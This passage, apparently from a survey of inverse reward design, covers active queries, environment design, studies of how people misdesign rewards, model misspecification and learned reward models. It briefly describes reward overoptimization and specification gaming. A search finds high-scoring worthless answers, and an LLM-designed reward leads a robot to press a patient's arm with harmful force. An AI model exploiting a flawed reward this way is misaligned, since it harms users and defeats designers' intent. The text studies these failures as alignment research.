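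The second term stops the agent from asking pointless questions. If it offered Alice two $8 daytime flights that differed only in seat colour, which she didn't care about, she might pick either. The agent would be as uncertain as possible about her answer, but knowing exactly what she wanted wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, so the gain would be zero.

Asking questions also makes the inference easier. The system supplies the alternatives, so nobody has to guess what else the designer might have written. The normalizing constant has only one term for each proxy in the query, and the system has already done the planning for each.

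Finding the best query is still a large search, since a pool of 100 proxies allows about 75 million queries of five. Mindermann and colleagues therefore build each query greedily. They start with a random proxy, try adding each of the others, keep the one with the highest expected gain, and repeat until the query is full. This takes at most about 500 evaluations. In their tests, it worked as well as searching through 10,000 random queries and was much faster.

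### Whole rewards or a few weights

A *discrete query* offers the designer a fixed set of complete reward functions. It takes little computation but can be hard to answer. If two rewards differ in many weights, each may lead to behaviour that is better in some respects and worse in others, and the designer has to decide which is better overall.

In a *feature query*, the designer sets the weights of only one or a few features, and the system fixes the rest. For example, the system might fix the weights on price and stops and ask Alice to move a slider for the weight on overnight flights until she likes the flight that the agent picks. One feature query can cover hundreds of possible rewards without Alice having to read through them.

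The system fixes the other weights so that Alice can answer by looking at what the agent would do. It would be much harder for her to give the correct weight on overnight flights in general, because she would have to think about every situation in which it might matter.

The fixed weights also affect how much the system learns. If the penalty for stops is very large, the agent may pick the same nonstop flight wherever Alice puts the slider. Mindermann and colleagues use a random search to find a good starting point for the fixed weights, then adjust them by gradient descent, a method that improves numbers in small steps. This took at most a few seconds per query on one graphics processor.

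Mindermann and colleagues give two reasons for using reward functions in the system's questions instead of simply showing Alice two flights. There are usually far fewer rewards to search through than trajectories, and behaviour that is optimal for *some* reward is easier for a person to understand than random behaviour. The two approaches differ little in the flight example, since each reward leads to a single flight. For a robot that moves through a building, the argument about understanding is plausible, and a later experiment with people supports it.

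### Tests with simulated designers

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, with 20 queries in each experiment. In the flight task, the agent chose from 100 flights, each described by 20 random numbers. In the navigation task, the agent had to stay near hot objects and away from cold ones in a 10×10 grid with walls and 20 objects. All the queries used one training environment. The researchers then measured regret in 100 new environments for an agent that planned with the posterior's average reward.

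One experiment compared random queries of different sizes with full IRD, in which the designer chooses from all 10,000 possible rewards. Full IRD was repeated 20 times to give it the same number of answers. Larger queries were better at first, because choosing the best of many options reveals a lot. But small queries led to lower regret than full IRD after as few as five answers. By then the system had mostly found the best behaviour in the training environment, and it could learn more only by comparing worse behaviours.

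Selecting queries by information gain worked substantially better than selecting them at random, especially later on, when a random query was unlikely to be about the little that remained uncertain. Feature queries worked well even with only one free weight.

The method could also learn a complicated reward from simple questions. When the true reward had hundreds of terms but the designer could answer only with linear rewards, feature queries still led to low regret, as long as the candidate true rewards included such terms. An engineer could therefore ask about a few features that people understand and still infer a reward that depends on finer details.

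Twenty queries is not many for this amount of uncertainty. Most of these experiments have a million candidates, and singling one out requires about 20 bits. The answer to a five-option query provides at most 2.3 bits, so it would take at least nine queries, even if they were perfectly chosen and answered.

These results depend on a simulated designer who chose her answers using the same formula that the system used to interpret them. Her accuracy also didn't fall as the queries got longer, which Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Larger discrete queries substantially reduced total regret in their tests, but a person comparing ten reward functions might well start guessing. The team proposed studies with real designers to find out.

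### Choosing the environment instead

If the training environment has no overnight flights, comparing the flights in it cannot show that Alice minds flying overnight. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that a system could avoid this problem by designing environments as well as queries.

Assisted Reward Design, a method by He and Dragan, does something similar for a practical reason. An engineer usually writes a reward that works in a few environments, then revises it each time it fails in a new one. Some failures appear only after the product is in use, so the method looks for them earlier. The system searches a large collection of simulated environments, proposes one, and shows the designer how the agent would behave there. She then writes a new proxy, either for all the environments so far or, as Ratner and colleagues recommend, for the new one alone.

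The system proposes the environment M with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the true reward:

f(M) = H(w | evidence so far) − E[H(w | evidence so far, M, next proxy)]

This is also information gain, but measured as the reduction in uncertainty about the reward instead of the answer. The two measures are equal because, on average, learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the reward as much as learning the reward would reduce uncertainty about the answer.

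An environment is informative when the rewards the robot is considering lead to different behavior there. Alice's proxy for the yard left the robot almost evenly split between grass weights of −2 and −8. The park helped separate them because the two weights lead to different routes there, whereas a second yard with the same layout would have helped little.

The system tends to find failures, though it does not look for them directly. If the most probable rewards lead to different behaviour in an environment, the designer's current proxy must lead to different behaviour from some of them, and may well lead to different behaviour from the true reward.

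The calculation requires several shortcuts. He and Dragan look only one proposal ahead, and they assume that the next proxy will equal the true reward. Even so, evaluating 64 possible environments against 500 sampled rewards takes 32,000 planning runs for each proposal. Doing these one at a time would have taken about three and a half hours on the cloud computer they used. Planning in batches reduced this to four minutes.

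### The driving experiments

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway, among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, including progress, control effort and distance from other vehicles. Different starting positions gave more environments than a designer could look through: about 274,000 for development and another 91,000 for testing, where the other cars tended to start closer.

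They compared the system's proposals with environments picked at random and with the most difficult environments, defined as those with cars and cones closest to the vehicle. With simulated designers, Assisted Reward Design led to significantly lower regret than either alternative, whether the designer wrote one reward for all the environments or a separate one for each. This held even though the simulated designers were much less reliable than the inference assumed, so the method did not depend on knowing the right β.

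Choosing crowded roads did worse, even though it is a natural way to test a car. The difficulty measure kept selecting similar scenes that earlier rewards had already dealt with. The system sometimes found failures on roads that looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a highway with only two other cars.

He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts had ten minutes to get used to the features, then designed rewards over four rounds for each way of choosing environments. The researchers count 36 designs across three random seeds. They told the experts to aim for their own preferred driving, which makes the study unusually relevant, because the participants of Ratner and colleagues only had to reproduce a path that somebody else had chosen.

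But it also meant that there was no true reward to compare the results with, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the system's proposals led to the fewest violations on average. The rules are an imperfect substitute for what the experts wanted. For example, they do not cover tailgating. Some of the failures that the experts rated as most serious broke none of the rules, including several in which the car narrowly missed another vehicle.

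He and Dragan presented an earlier version of the work at a workshop in 2020. It mentions a "case study with end users", but the end users were He and Dragan themselves. They answered the queries without knowing which method had produced them, and again their own method led to the fewest violations. Hiding the method was sensible, but people who have built a system and chosen its features are not typical users, so the later study is much better evidence.

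The method can find only failures that its simulator can produce. He and Dragan warn that if the world differs drastically from the development environments, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated. If Alice's simulator contained lava, the system might propose a map with lava on it, and she could add a penalty for it. She could also add a new feature at this point, and the method would then reinterpret all her earlier proxies with that feature included.

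### What people find easy to judge

More recent work has tested whether people can answer such questions. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses an environment and a pair of behaviours together. It samples several rewards from its posterior, keeps those that differ most, and plans the best trajectory for each. It then finds the pair of trajectories whose comparison would be most informative. An outer search repeats this in different environments, for example by changing a grass path to gravel.

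They tested it with 25 people, who compared six pairs of trajectories chosen by each of three methods for each task. In one task, a robot arm had to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to keep off asphalt. One alternative method showed random trajectories in random environments. The other stayed in one environment and showed trajectories close to the best for the average of its posterior. The table gives median results.

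| | CRED | Random trajectories | Near the current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the true reward, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of comparison (out of 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but CRED's other advantages in accuracy were.

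The method that uses random trajectories was competitive with CRED on the delivery task when the users were simulated, but with real people it was clearly worse, and they found its questions harder. People find it difficult to say which of two aimless routes they prefer, while a simulated user compares any two sets of feature totals with equal ease, however strange the behaviour behind them. This supports the suggestion that a system should show behaviour that makes sense under some reward, and it is a reason to be wary of results from simulated designers alone.

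*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of methods for learning rewards from human preferences. The review found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the methods proposed between 2012 and 2024 on people other than themselves.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied designers who tune reward weights by hand. Eleven people who work with reinforcement learning set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers had already compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. Every participant could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, and six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the researcher's choices. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per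 cent for the others.

With so few people, the size of that difference is very uncertain. The score also saved little work, as participants who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that learning the weights directly from the comparisons would be better.

Both studies, like those of Ratner and colleagues, told participants which preferences to express, so neither tested designers who have not fully worked out what they want.

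### Questions without an environment

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) use no environments and instead ask "would you rather" questions about invented outcomes. For a navigation app, a question might be whether a driver would rather have a 20-minute trip that costs $5 or a free 30-minute trip. Each answer rules out a large part of the remaining possible reward weights. The number of questions needed grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of weights and κ increases with n and with the precision required, so making the weights much more precise takes relatively few extra questions.

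This efficiency depends on consistent answers. Shi and Knox treat every answer as a strict constraint, so if the driver makes one mistake, the method may permanently rule out her true weights. Under the IRD formula, a mistaken answer makes the true reward less probable but never impossible, and later answers can correct the error.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, also ask about imagined outcomes. Their method is for problems such as setting pandemic restrictions or insulin doses, where trying out bad policies would be costly or dangerous. One question might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two features, which they suspect makes them easier to compare. With simulated answers, the method needed no more comparisons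 than one that used real trajectories. But all the answers came from a formula or a language model, so the experiments do not show whether people find such questions easier. They also acknowledge that many of the imagined outcomes may be physically impossible, and a person might reasonably hesitate over those.

With either method, one could ask Alice about lava without building a map that contains lava. But somebody would still have to list lava as a feature, and forgetting to do so was the original problem.

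### When a question is worth asking

Every question takes up the designer's time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a study in which ten people with experience of reinforcement learning each spent about two hours comparing simulated behaviours. When they could explore groups of behaviours instead of judging one pair after another, the resulting agents earned 60.9 per cent more reward on average. How a system presents its questions may therefore matter as much as which questions it picks.

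Information gain is also an imperfect guide to whether a question is worth asking. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a system that tries to learn as much as possible about the reward may ask about situations the agent already knows to avoid. The paper proposes choosing questions by how much they help the agent behave well.

For example, suppose Alice's robot, at the edge of the lava, is sure that lava is harmful but thinks its weight is equally likely to be −100 or −1,000. A reliable answer from Alice about which weight is correct would provide one bit of information, but it would be useless because the robot would take the dirt path either way.

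If the weight is equally likely to be −10 or +10, an answer provides the same one bit but is much more valuable. Without it, the cautious robot takes the dirt path and scores −7. With it, the robot still scores −7 if lava is harmful, but crosses the lava and scores +7 if lava is good, for an average of 0. The answer is therefore worth an average of 7 points per trip. If answering is as bad for Alice as losing 10 points, asking is worthwhile when the robot will make the same trip every day, but not when it will make the trip only once.

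## When the assumptions about the designer are wrong

Every inference so far assumes that the designer considered a training environment the robot knows about, that she correctly predicted what an agent would do there under each reward, that her mistakes are random, and that the robot's candidates include her true reward. If one of these assumptions is false, the posterior may be too wide, so the robot takes detours and asks questions it doesn't need. The posterior may instead be narrow and wrong, which is worse because the robot then has no reason to be careful or to ask.

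### How people write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), found the same for all eight publications whose authors described their process. Those authors had written a linear reward and adjusted it by hand until the algorithm learned to drive acceptably.

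This seems to suit IRD, which assumes that designers judge a reward by the behaviour it produces. But Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people do it, and the results were poor. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or studied it in depth. They had an hour to train an agent in a version of the hunger-and-thirst grid that Singh and colleagues used. The score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent wasn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

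A correct reward was easy to write. It gave 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step, and any of the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of the participants added further incentives. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 53 per cent submitted one that did not express the task, because even an agent that optimized it almost perfectly would have fallen short of the best score in some layouts.

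The main cause was that participants misunderstood how the agent uses the numbers. An agent maximizes the *total* reward over time, but 83 per cent of the participants used the numbers to rate how good each state was. One of them gave 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. These ratings look reasonable, but Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. The agent walks to the food (9 × 0.3), eats for about ten steps until it gets thirsty (10 × 1), and walks back hungry and thirsty (9 × −1). That adds up to 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, assuming the agent doesn't get thirsty before it reaches the food, which it has a 61 per cent chance of doing. Standing at the water and drinking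 earns up to 0.3 per step.

A robot that applied IRD to these four numbers would work out the same behaviour, assume that the participant wanted something close to it, and conclude that the goal was to stand at the water. The formula allows for designers who choose rewards badly, but it assumes that they know what behaviour those rewards will produce.

### Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

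Designers who do run their agents can still mislead the robot, because the learning algorithm they watch may not plan well, though IRD usually assumes it does. Suppose Alice doesn't want the robot to cross grass. Her yard still has a dirt path and a quicker route across the grass, but her learning algorithm finds the dirt path first and stops exploring. The robot keeps to the dirt even with a grass weight of 0, so Alice is satisfied and writes 0.

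The robot that later reads this reward assumes that Alice's algorithm is a competent planner. A competent planner would have crossed the grass, so the robot assigns a probability of 88 per cent to Alice not minding grass. The correct probability is 50 per cent. Her algorithm would have taken the dirt path with either of the weights she could have chosen, so her choice gave no evidence about whether she minds grass.

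Booth and colleagues found that how well a reward works depends strongly on the algorithm. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the hunger task and ranked the rewards by the true score their agents achieved. They then changed the *discount factor* γ, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward did several times better with γ = 0.8 than with γ = 0.99.

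Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written, all of which would have led a near-perfect planner to the right behaviour in easy layouts. Most of the algorithms' rankings of these rewards were unrelated to each other. Under one reward, DDQN averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over its training, while A2C averaged 107. In 30 further runs the gap was smaller but still large, at roughly 139,000 steps against 15,000, based on the midpoints of the reported intervals.

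The participants' final choices reflected these quirks. Booth and colleagues found that, of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. A robot that treats their final choice as a judgment about the task would partly be learning about the software they used.

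### Environments that nobody recorded

The robot also has to know which environments the designer considered, and a mistake about this can undo the main benefit of IRD. Suppose the simulator at Alice's company includes maps with lava, and the robot wrongly assumes that she tested her reward on one with two routes, a three-step route with one step on lava and a seven-step route on dirt. She could have given lava a reward of 0 or −10, and she chose 0, which leads the robot across the lava. She would have had only a 0.25 per cent chance of choosing 0 if lava were harmful, but would almost certainly have chosen it if lava were good, so the robot would treat her choice as strong evidence that lava is good rather than harmful.

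The robot therefore assigns a 99.75 per cent probability to lava being good. Worst-case planning won't protect it, because ten samples from this posterior have only a 2 per cent chance of including a reward that penalizes lava. The opposite mistake is milder. If Alice did test her reward on lava and the robot doesn't know it, the probability stays at 50 per cent and the robot takes needless detours.

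When the robot is unsure which maps Alice considered, it can average over the possibilities. If it gives an even chance that she tested on lava, its probability that lava is harmful falls only to 25 per cent. Ten samples would then have a 94 per cent chance of including a candidate reward in which lava is harmful, and the robot would go round the lava. A little doubt about the training environment protects the robot, but it also makes the robot slower to accept that Alice has tested something when she has.

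In the hunger study, even the people who ran the experiment would have had trouble naming each participant's training environment. The food and water moved to new corners every time a participant trained an agent, and the reward was supposed to work in all 12 possible layouts. When food and water were close together, 25 of the 30 rewards worked. When they were at opposite corners, only 14 did. So at least 11 participants wrote a reward that worked in some layouts but not others, and a robot that assumed they had considered every layout would misinterpret their rewards.

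Published work seldom provides the missing details. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on autonomous driving and found that only one fully described the reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. They had to get the rest from the authors. The posterior also depends on the list of rewards that a designer might have written instead, which is just as hard to reconstruct. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the effects of errors in such lists.

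### When no candidate fits

A robot that doesn't have the true reward among its candidates can become more confident in a wrong one as it gets more evidence. Suppose Alice minds wet grass, which the robot churns into mud, but doesn't mind dry grass. The robot has no feature for wetness and considers only "minds grass" and "doesn't mind grass". Alice writes rewards for ten yards like the first, with −2 for the six that are wet and 0 for the four that are dry.

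As before, each −2 multiplies the odds that she minds grass by 7.4, and each 0 divides them by 7.4. Her ten rewards include six −2s and four 0s, so the odds come to 55 to 1. The robot is therefore 98 per cent sure that she minds grass, despite the four 0s, and will take long detours round every dry lawn.

An engineer could find signs of this failure by counting Alice's apparent mistakes. With β = 1, the robot expects her to make the worse choice in about 12 per cent of these yards, so the chance of four or more such choices in ten yards should be only about 2 per cent. Seeing that many would be a reason to suspect a missing feature.

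### Errors that all go in the same direction

In the IRD formula, a designer's mistakes on different rewards are independent, so they tend to cancel out, but systematic mistakes accumulate. Suppose Alice, who always underweights rare harms, writes rewards for ten gardens, each with a short cut past a pond. The short cut saves one step, worth 1, but gives the robot a 2 per cent chance of falling in. A fall is as bad for her as losing 100, so the risk amounts to an average loss of 2 and the short cut isn't worth taking. But she treats unlikely accidents as if they were a tenth as bad, so she counts the risk as a loss of only 0.2, and in every garden she writes a reward that leads the robot past the pond.

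The robot considers two weights for a fall, −10 and −100, and starts by treating them as equally likely. It assumes that the designer makes random errors with β = 1 and that in each garden she could have written a reward for either route. If the weight were −10, the short cut would be 0.8 better than the way round, and she would write a reward for it with probability 0.69. If the weight were −100, the short cut would be 1 worse, and the probability would be 0.27.

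| Gardens seen | Probability that a fall is worth −100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.008% |

A designer with the same true reward but purely random errors would have chosen the short cut in about three gardens out of ten, and the robot would have ended up 96 per cent sure of the correct weight. The same amount of evidence from the biased designer makes the robot nearly certain of the wrong weight.

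The danger comes when the robot leaves the gardens. Suppose an icy path along a canal saves ten steps but has a 50 per cent chance of a fall. The path scores 5 more than the safe route if a fall has a weight of −10, but 40 less with the true weight of −100. Even a cautious robot would take it, because 100 samples from its posterior would probably include no reward with the true weight.

Asking Alice to check her reward might not reveal the problem. If she compared the two routes, she would prefer the short cut for the same reason she wrote the reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of trajectories, and warns that the measure may mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

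This bias is invented, and Booth and colleagues did not test for it. But most of their participants did have the habit of rating states, so getting rewards from several designers and multiplying the likelihoods would have strengthened the mistake.

### The same loop run by a language model

Trial-and-error design can produce one-sided errors even without a human designer. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, studies systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. The study abbreviates "iterative reward design" to IRD, but it is not about inverse reward design.

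It compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks and tests 30 design choices by switching each one on. Only four clearly helped. One was to evaluate the version of the agent that scored highest on its own reward during training, so even when a designer looks at an agent affects which rewards seem good.

The study also measured how far the rewards were from the reference reward supplied with each task. On this scale, 0 means two rewards lead to the same best behaviour, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. Over five rounds of revision on ten manipulation tasks, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in 10. Closer rewards did not produce better scores either. This supports judging a proxy by the behaviour it produces, as IRD does, instead of by its resemblance to the true reward.

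But the behaviour was often not what anyone wanted. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated how natural the movement looked. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained agents earned at least 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two raters from the research team are a very small sample. The failure is harder to dispute in another task, where a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

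A search that selects rewards by a score does not penalize harms that the score leaves out, so it will tend to make the same kind of error in every round. An inverse method that treated the results as good behaviour with random mistakes would have the same problem as the robot in the gardens.

### What a wrong model can tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly how people can deviate from the standard models of human behaviour without making the inferred reward wrong. They studied inference from actions, with unlimited data, so their results apply to written rewards only by analogy. The analogy is close for their *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which people choose actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with value, because IRD assumes designers choose proxy rewards in the same way.

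They call a model robust to an error if the inferred reward is still equivalent to the true one, and they use two standards of equivalence. The stricter standard requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order, and under it the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. The looser standard requires only that the rewards have the same optimal policies, and under it the Boltzmann model tolerates any pattern of mistakes in which the best action is always the most likely one. A model that assumes perfect choices, the limit as β grows, tolerates no errors under either standard.

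This explains the problem in the gardens. Alice's errors do not have to follow the exponential formula, as long as she chooses the better reward more often than the worse one. A systematic bias is dangerous when it makes the wrong choice the most common.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate were surprised by the sensitivity to the discount factor, because researchers often choose this factor somewhat arbitrarily and it is hard to recover afterwards. This sensitivity, together with the rankings that Booth and colleagues found, is a strong reason to record the discount factor.

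Both standards are all-or-nothing, but Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount to give a nearly correct reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether small errors in the model lead to proportionally small errors in the reward, which matters because no model of people will ever be exactly right.

### Designers who write for the robot

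A designer may also know that the robot will interpret her reward, and choose the reward to teach the robot something. Milli and Dragan asked whether a robot should assume this in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). They call a person *literal* if she simply pursues her goal, and *pedagogic* if she acts to inform a robot that assumes she is literal.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement beside a lawn and tries to work out whether walking on grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes a literal person becomes 67 per cent sure that walking on grass is forbidden. One that assumes a pedagogic person becomes certain, and may be wrong if the person was literal.

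The same thing could happen with lava. Hadfield-Menell observed that a designer who expected lava would put some in the training environment. A robot that assumed its designer was this thoughtful could infer from the absence of lava that she doesn't mind it. But Alice forgot about lava, so the robot would drive into it.

Milli and Dragan prove that the literal assumption is safer in any game in which the person and the robot share the same payoff U. Let H₀ be a literal person and R₀ the robot that responds best to her, and let H₁ be a pedagogic person and R₁ the robot that responds best to *her*. Then

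U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer two steps hold because each robot is the best response to its own kind of person. The middle step holds because the pedagogic person does at least as well with R₀ as the literal person. So wrongly assuming that someone is literal is never worse than wrongly assuming that she is pedagogic.

The proof applies at any level of mutual adjustment, and IRD is a game of this kind, so the proof partly answers Filan's question about how many rounds to allow. When nobody knows how the designer was thinking, it is safer for the robot to assume she wrote for a literal agent. However, the proof requires the robot to respond *best* to the person it assumes, which here means maximizing expected reward. Worst-case planning doesn't do that, so the proof may not apply to a robot that plans this way.

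Milli and Dragan also tested the idea on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. Some had tried to teach a learner which coloured tiles were safe, and the others had only tried to score points. For both groups, the robot that assumed literal behaviour inferred the reward at least as accurately as the one that assumed teaching. Even in the group that was trying to teach, 30 per cent of people were described better by the literal model than by the pedagogic one. None of the work covered here makes the same comparison for written rewards, but designers seem unlikely to be more uniform than these demonstrators.

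### Possible repairs and what they cost

A broader set of candidate rewards helps when the true reward is missing from the original set. If the robot could also consider "minds only wet grass", Alice's ten rewards would make it more than 99.9 per cent sure of that. But somebody has to think of including wetness, and a cautious robot will also avoid each new feature that the training environments don't test. A broader set doesn't correct for bias either. Adding a candidate weight of −1,000 for a fall would not help in the gardens, because Alice's choices are even stronger evidence against −1,000 than against −100.

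Lowering β makes the robot less confident in everything, so it also learns less from Alice's good choices. With β = 0.1, the robot would still assign a 29 per cent probability to a fall being worth −100 after ten gardens, high enough for a cautious robot to avoid the ice. After fifty gardens, that probability would drop to about 1 per cent, so a low β only postpones the mistake. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, the Boltzmann model is also more robust to a wrong β than to any other error, so adjusting β addresses the least serious problem.

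Modelling the bias itself would be more direct. Booth and colleagues recommend studying designers' systematic errors and building them into a method based on IRD. Suppose the robot in the gardens assigns an even chance that Alice gives rare harms a tenth of their true weight. After ten gardens, it still gives a weight of −100 a probability of 27 per cent, so it stays careful. But an unbiased designer who thinks a fall is worth −10 would have written the same ten rewards, and the robot would be just as careful with her. To tell the two designers apart, the robot needs evidence from outside the gardens, such as a harm whose true weight it already knows.

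A model that predicts people better may make the inference worse. Milli and Dragan constructed a small example in which the better predictor of nine observations gives their true causes a joint probability of 0.125, while the worse predictor gives them 0.148. (The paper prints an exponent of 3 where its own data require 2; using 3 would reverse the comparison.) Similarly, they found in practice that a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models fitted the teachers much better than either model alone, but the robot that used it was no more accurate. An error model should therefore be tested on whether it recovers known goals, as well as on how well it predicts what designers write.

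Keeping a record of the design process seems the most useful of these repairs. If Alice had logged that her robot took the dirt path with a grass weight of 0, the later robot wouldn't need to guess how her algorithm behaved, and it would correctly stay at 50 per cent. A log could also list the environments she looked at, the discount factor, and the rewards she rejected. Each rejection is a comparison between two behaviours, much like an answer to one of Mindermann and colleagues' queries. Writing a separate reward for each environment, as Ratner and colleagues propose, records part of this automatically.

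Keeping the log takes some effort, and it is easy to misinterpret. Only half of the participants in the hunger study named a specific error before changing a reward. Some of the others were trying numbers to see what would happen, and many abandoned a reward that worked better than the one they submitted. A robot that assumed every revision was an improvement would mistake this experimenting for evidence of what the designer wants. A log also shows which environments a designer opened, but not what she noticed in them.

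## Learned reward models, rubrics and machine-written rewards

Many rewards have no single human designer. The reward that trains a chatbot may be a neural network fitted to thousands of human comparisons, a written list of criteria that another model applies, or code that a language model wrote. To interpret any of these with IRD, we have to specify what the proxy is, who chose it, which situations they had in mind, and what other rewards they could have chosen.

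### What takes the place of each input

The most familiar learned reward comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a score R, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people pick:

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

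Finally, they train a language model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A *rubric* replaces the comparisons with written criteria, and a language model scores each answer against them.

| Input of IRD | Reward model trained on comparisons | Rubric | Code written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The trained network | The criteria together with the judge that applies them | The code |
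| Chooser | An algorithm that fits people's picks | The author of the criteria | A search that keeps the best-scoring candidate |
| Training environment | The prompts and answers people compared | The answers the author had in mind | The simulator |
| Alternatives | Every other setting of the network's weights | Other criteria the author could have written | The other candidates in the search |

Rubrics are closest to Alice's case, because someone writes them for a purpose. Suppose a rubric's author asks for accuracy and clarity but doesn't mention invented references, because none of the answers she had read contained any. IRD would not treat this omission as evidence that she doesn't mind them, just as it doesn't treat Alice's silence about lava as evidence that Alice doesn't mind lava. The comparison is weaker if the rubric's author tested it only by scoring existing answers, because she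 never saw what a model trained on it would write. The proxy also depends on which model acts as the judge, since different models apply the same criteria differently.

### Fitted to data, not chosen for behaviour

The learned reward model fits IRD worst. The formula for people's picks is the one IRD uses for a designer with β = 1 and two options, but people pick between answers, whereas Alice picked between reward functions. An algorithm adjusted the reward network's weights to match those picks before any model had trained on the network's rewards, so nobody chose the network for the behaviour it leads to.

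A network can match the picks very well and still lead to bad behaviour. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained reward models on pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, then used them to select the best of up to 12,500 answers to a prompt. If such a network gave its highest score to a kind of worthless answer that makes up one in 10,000 answers, about nine of the training pairs would contain one, far too few to affect the fit noticeably. But a search through 12,500 answers would have a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one, and would then select it. Anyone who applied the IRD formula to this network would be assuming that somebody had seen this result and approved, and would conclude that people want worthless answers.

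It makes more sense to apply Bayes' rule to the comparisons themselves than to the finished network. This keeps IRD's uncertainty about the true reward but drops its model of a designer. An engineer who trains language models on several reward models and keeps the reward model that gives the best results makes the kind of choice IRD describes, but may have only a handful of options.

### A language model as reward designer

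*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges each reward function by the behaviour it produces. The system starts with an instruction, such as to walk to a package and push it gently to a target. GPT-5, a vision-language model, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a simulated robot on each function and records videos. GPT-5 then scores every subtask in each video from 0 to 1 and describes what went wrong. The system keeps the reward function with the highest average score, revises it, and repeats the process for five rounds.

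Eureka, a 2023 system, ran a similar loop but revised its code using only numbers, such as the totals for each part of the reward. The two systems had comparable success rates on four tasks with a simulated humanoid, but Eureka's robots sometimes kicked or threw the package, while the newer system's robots followed the instructions more closely. On 12 tabletop tasks, the newer system had a success rate of 0.90 and a score of 0.95 for following instructions.

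The second of these figures comes from another language model, GPT-4.1, which rated the videos. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 overlook the same faults, the system can select a faulty reward and still get a high rating.

This is a search for a better score. Lee and colleagues define the goal as finding the reward R that maximizes

S(L(E, R), I)

where L trains a policy in environment E, and S scores how well its behaviour matches the instruction I. GPT-5 does interpret the instruction, and it rewrites subtasks that turn out to be vague. But the system returns a single reward and keeps no probabilities over what the person might want. If the instruction doesn't mention scratches on the floor, the system has no way to represent doubt about whether they matter.

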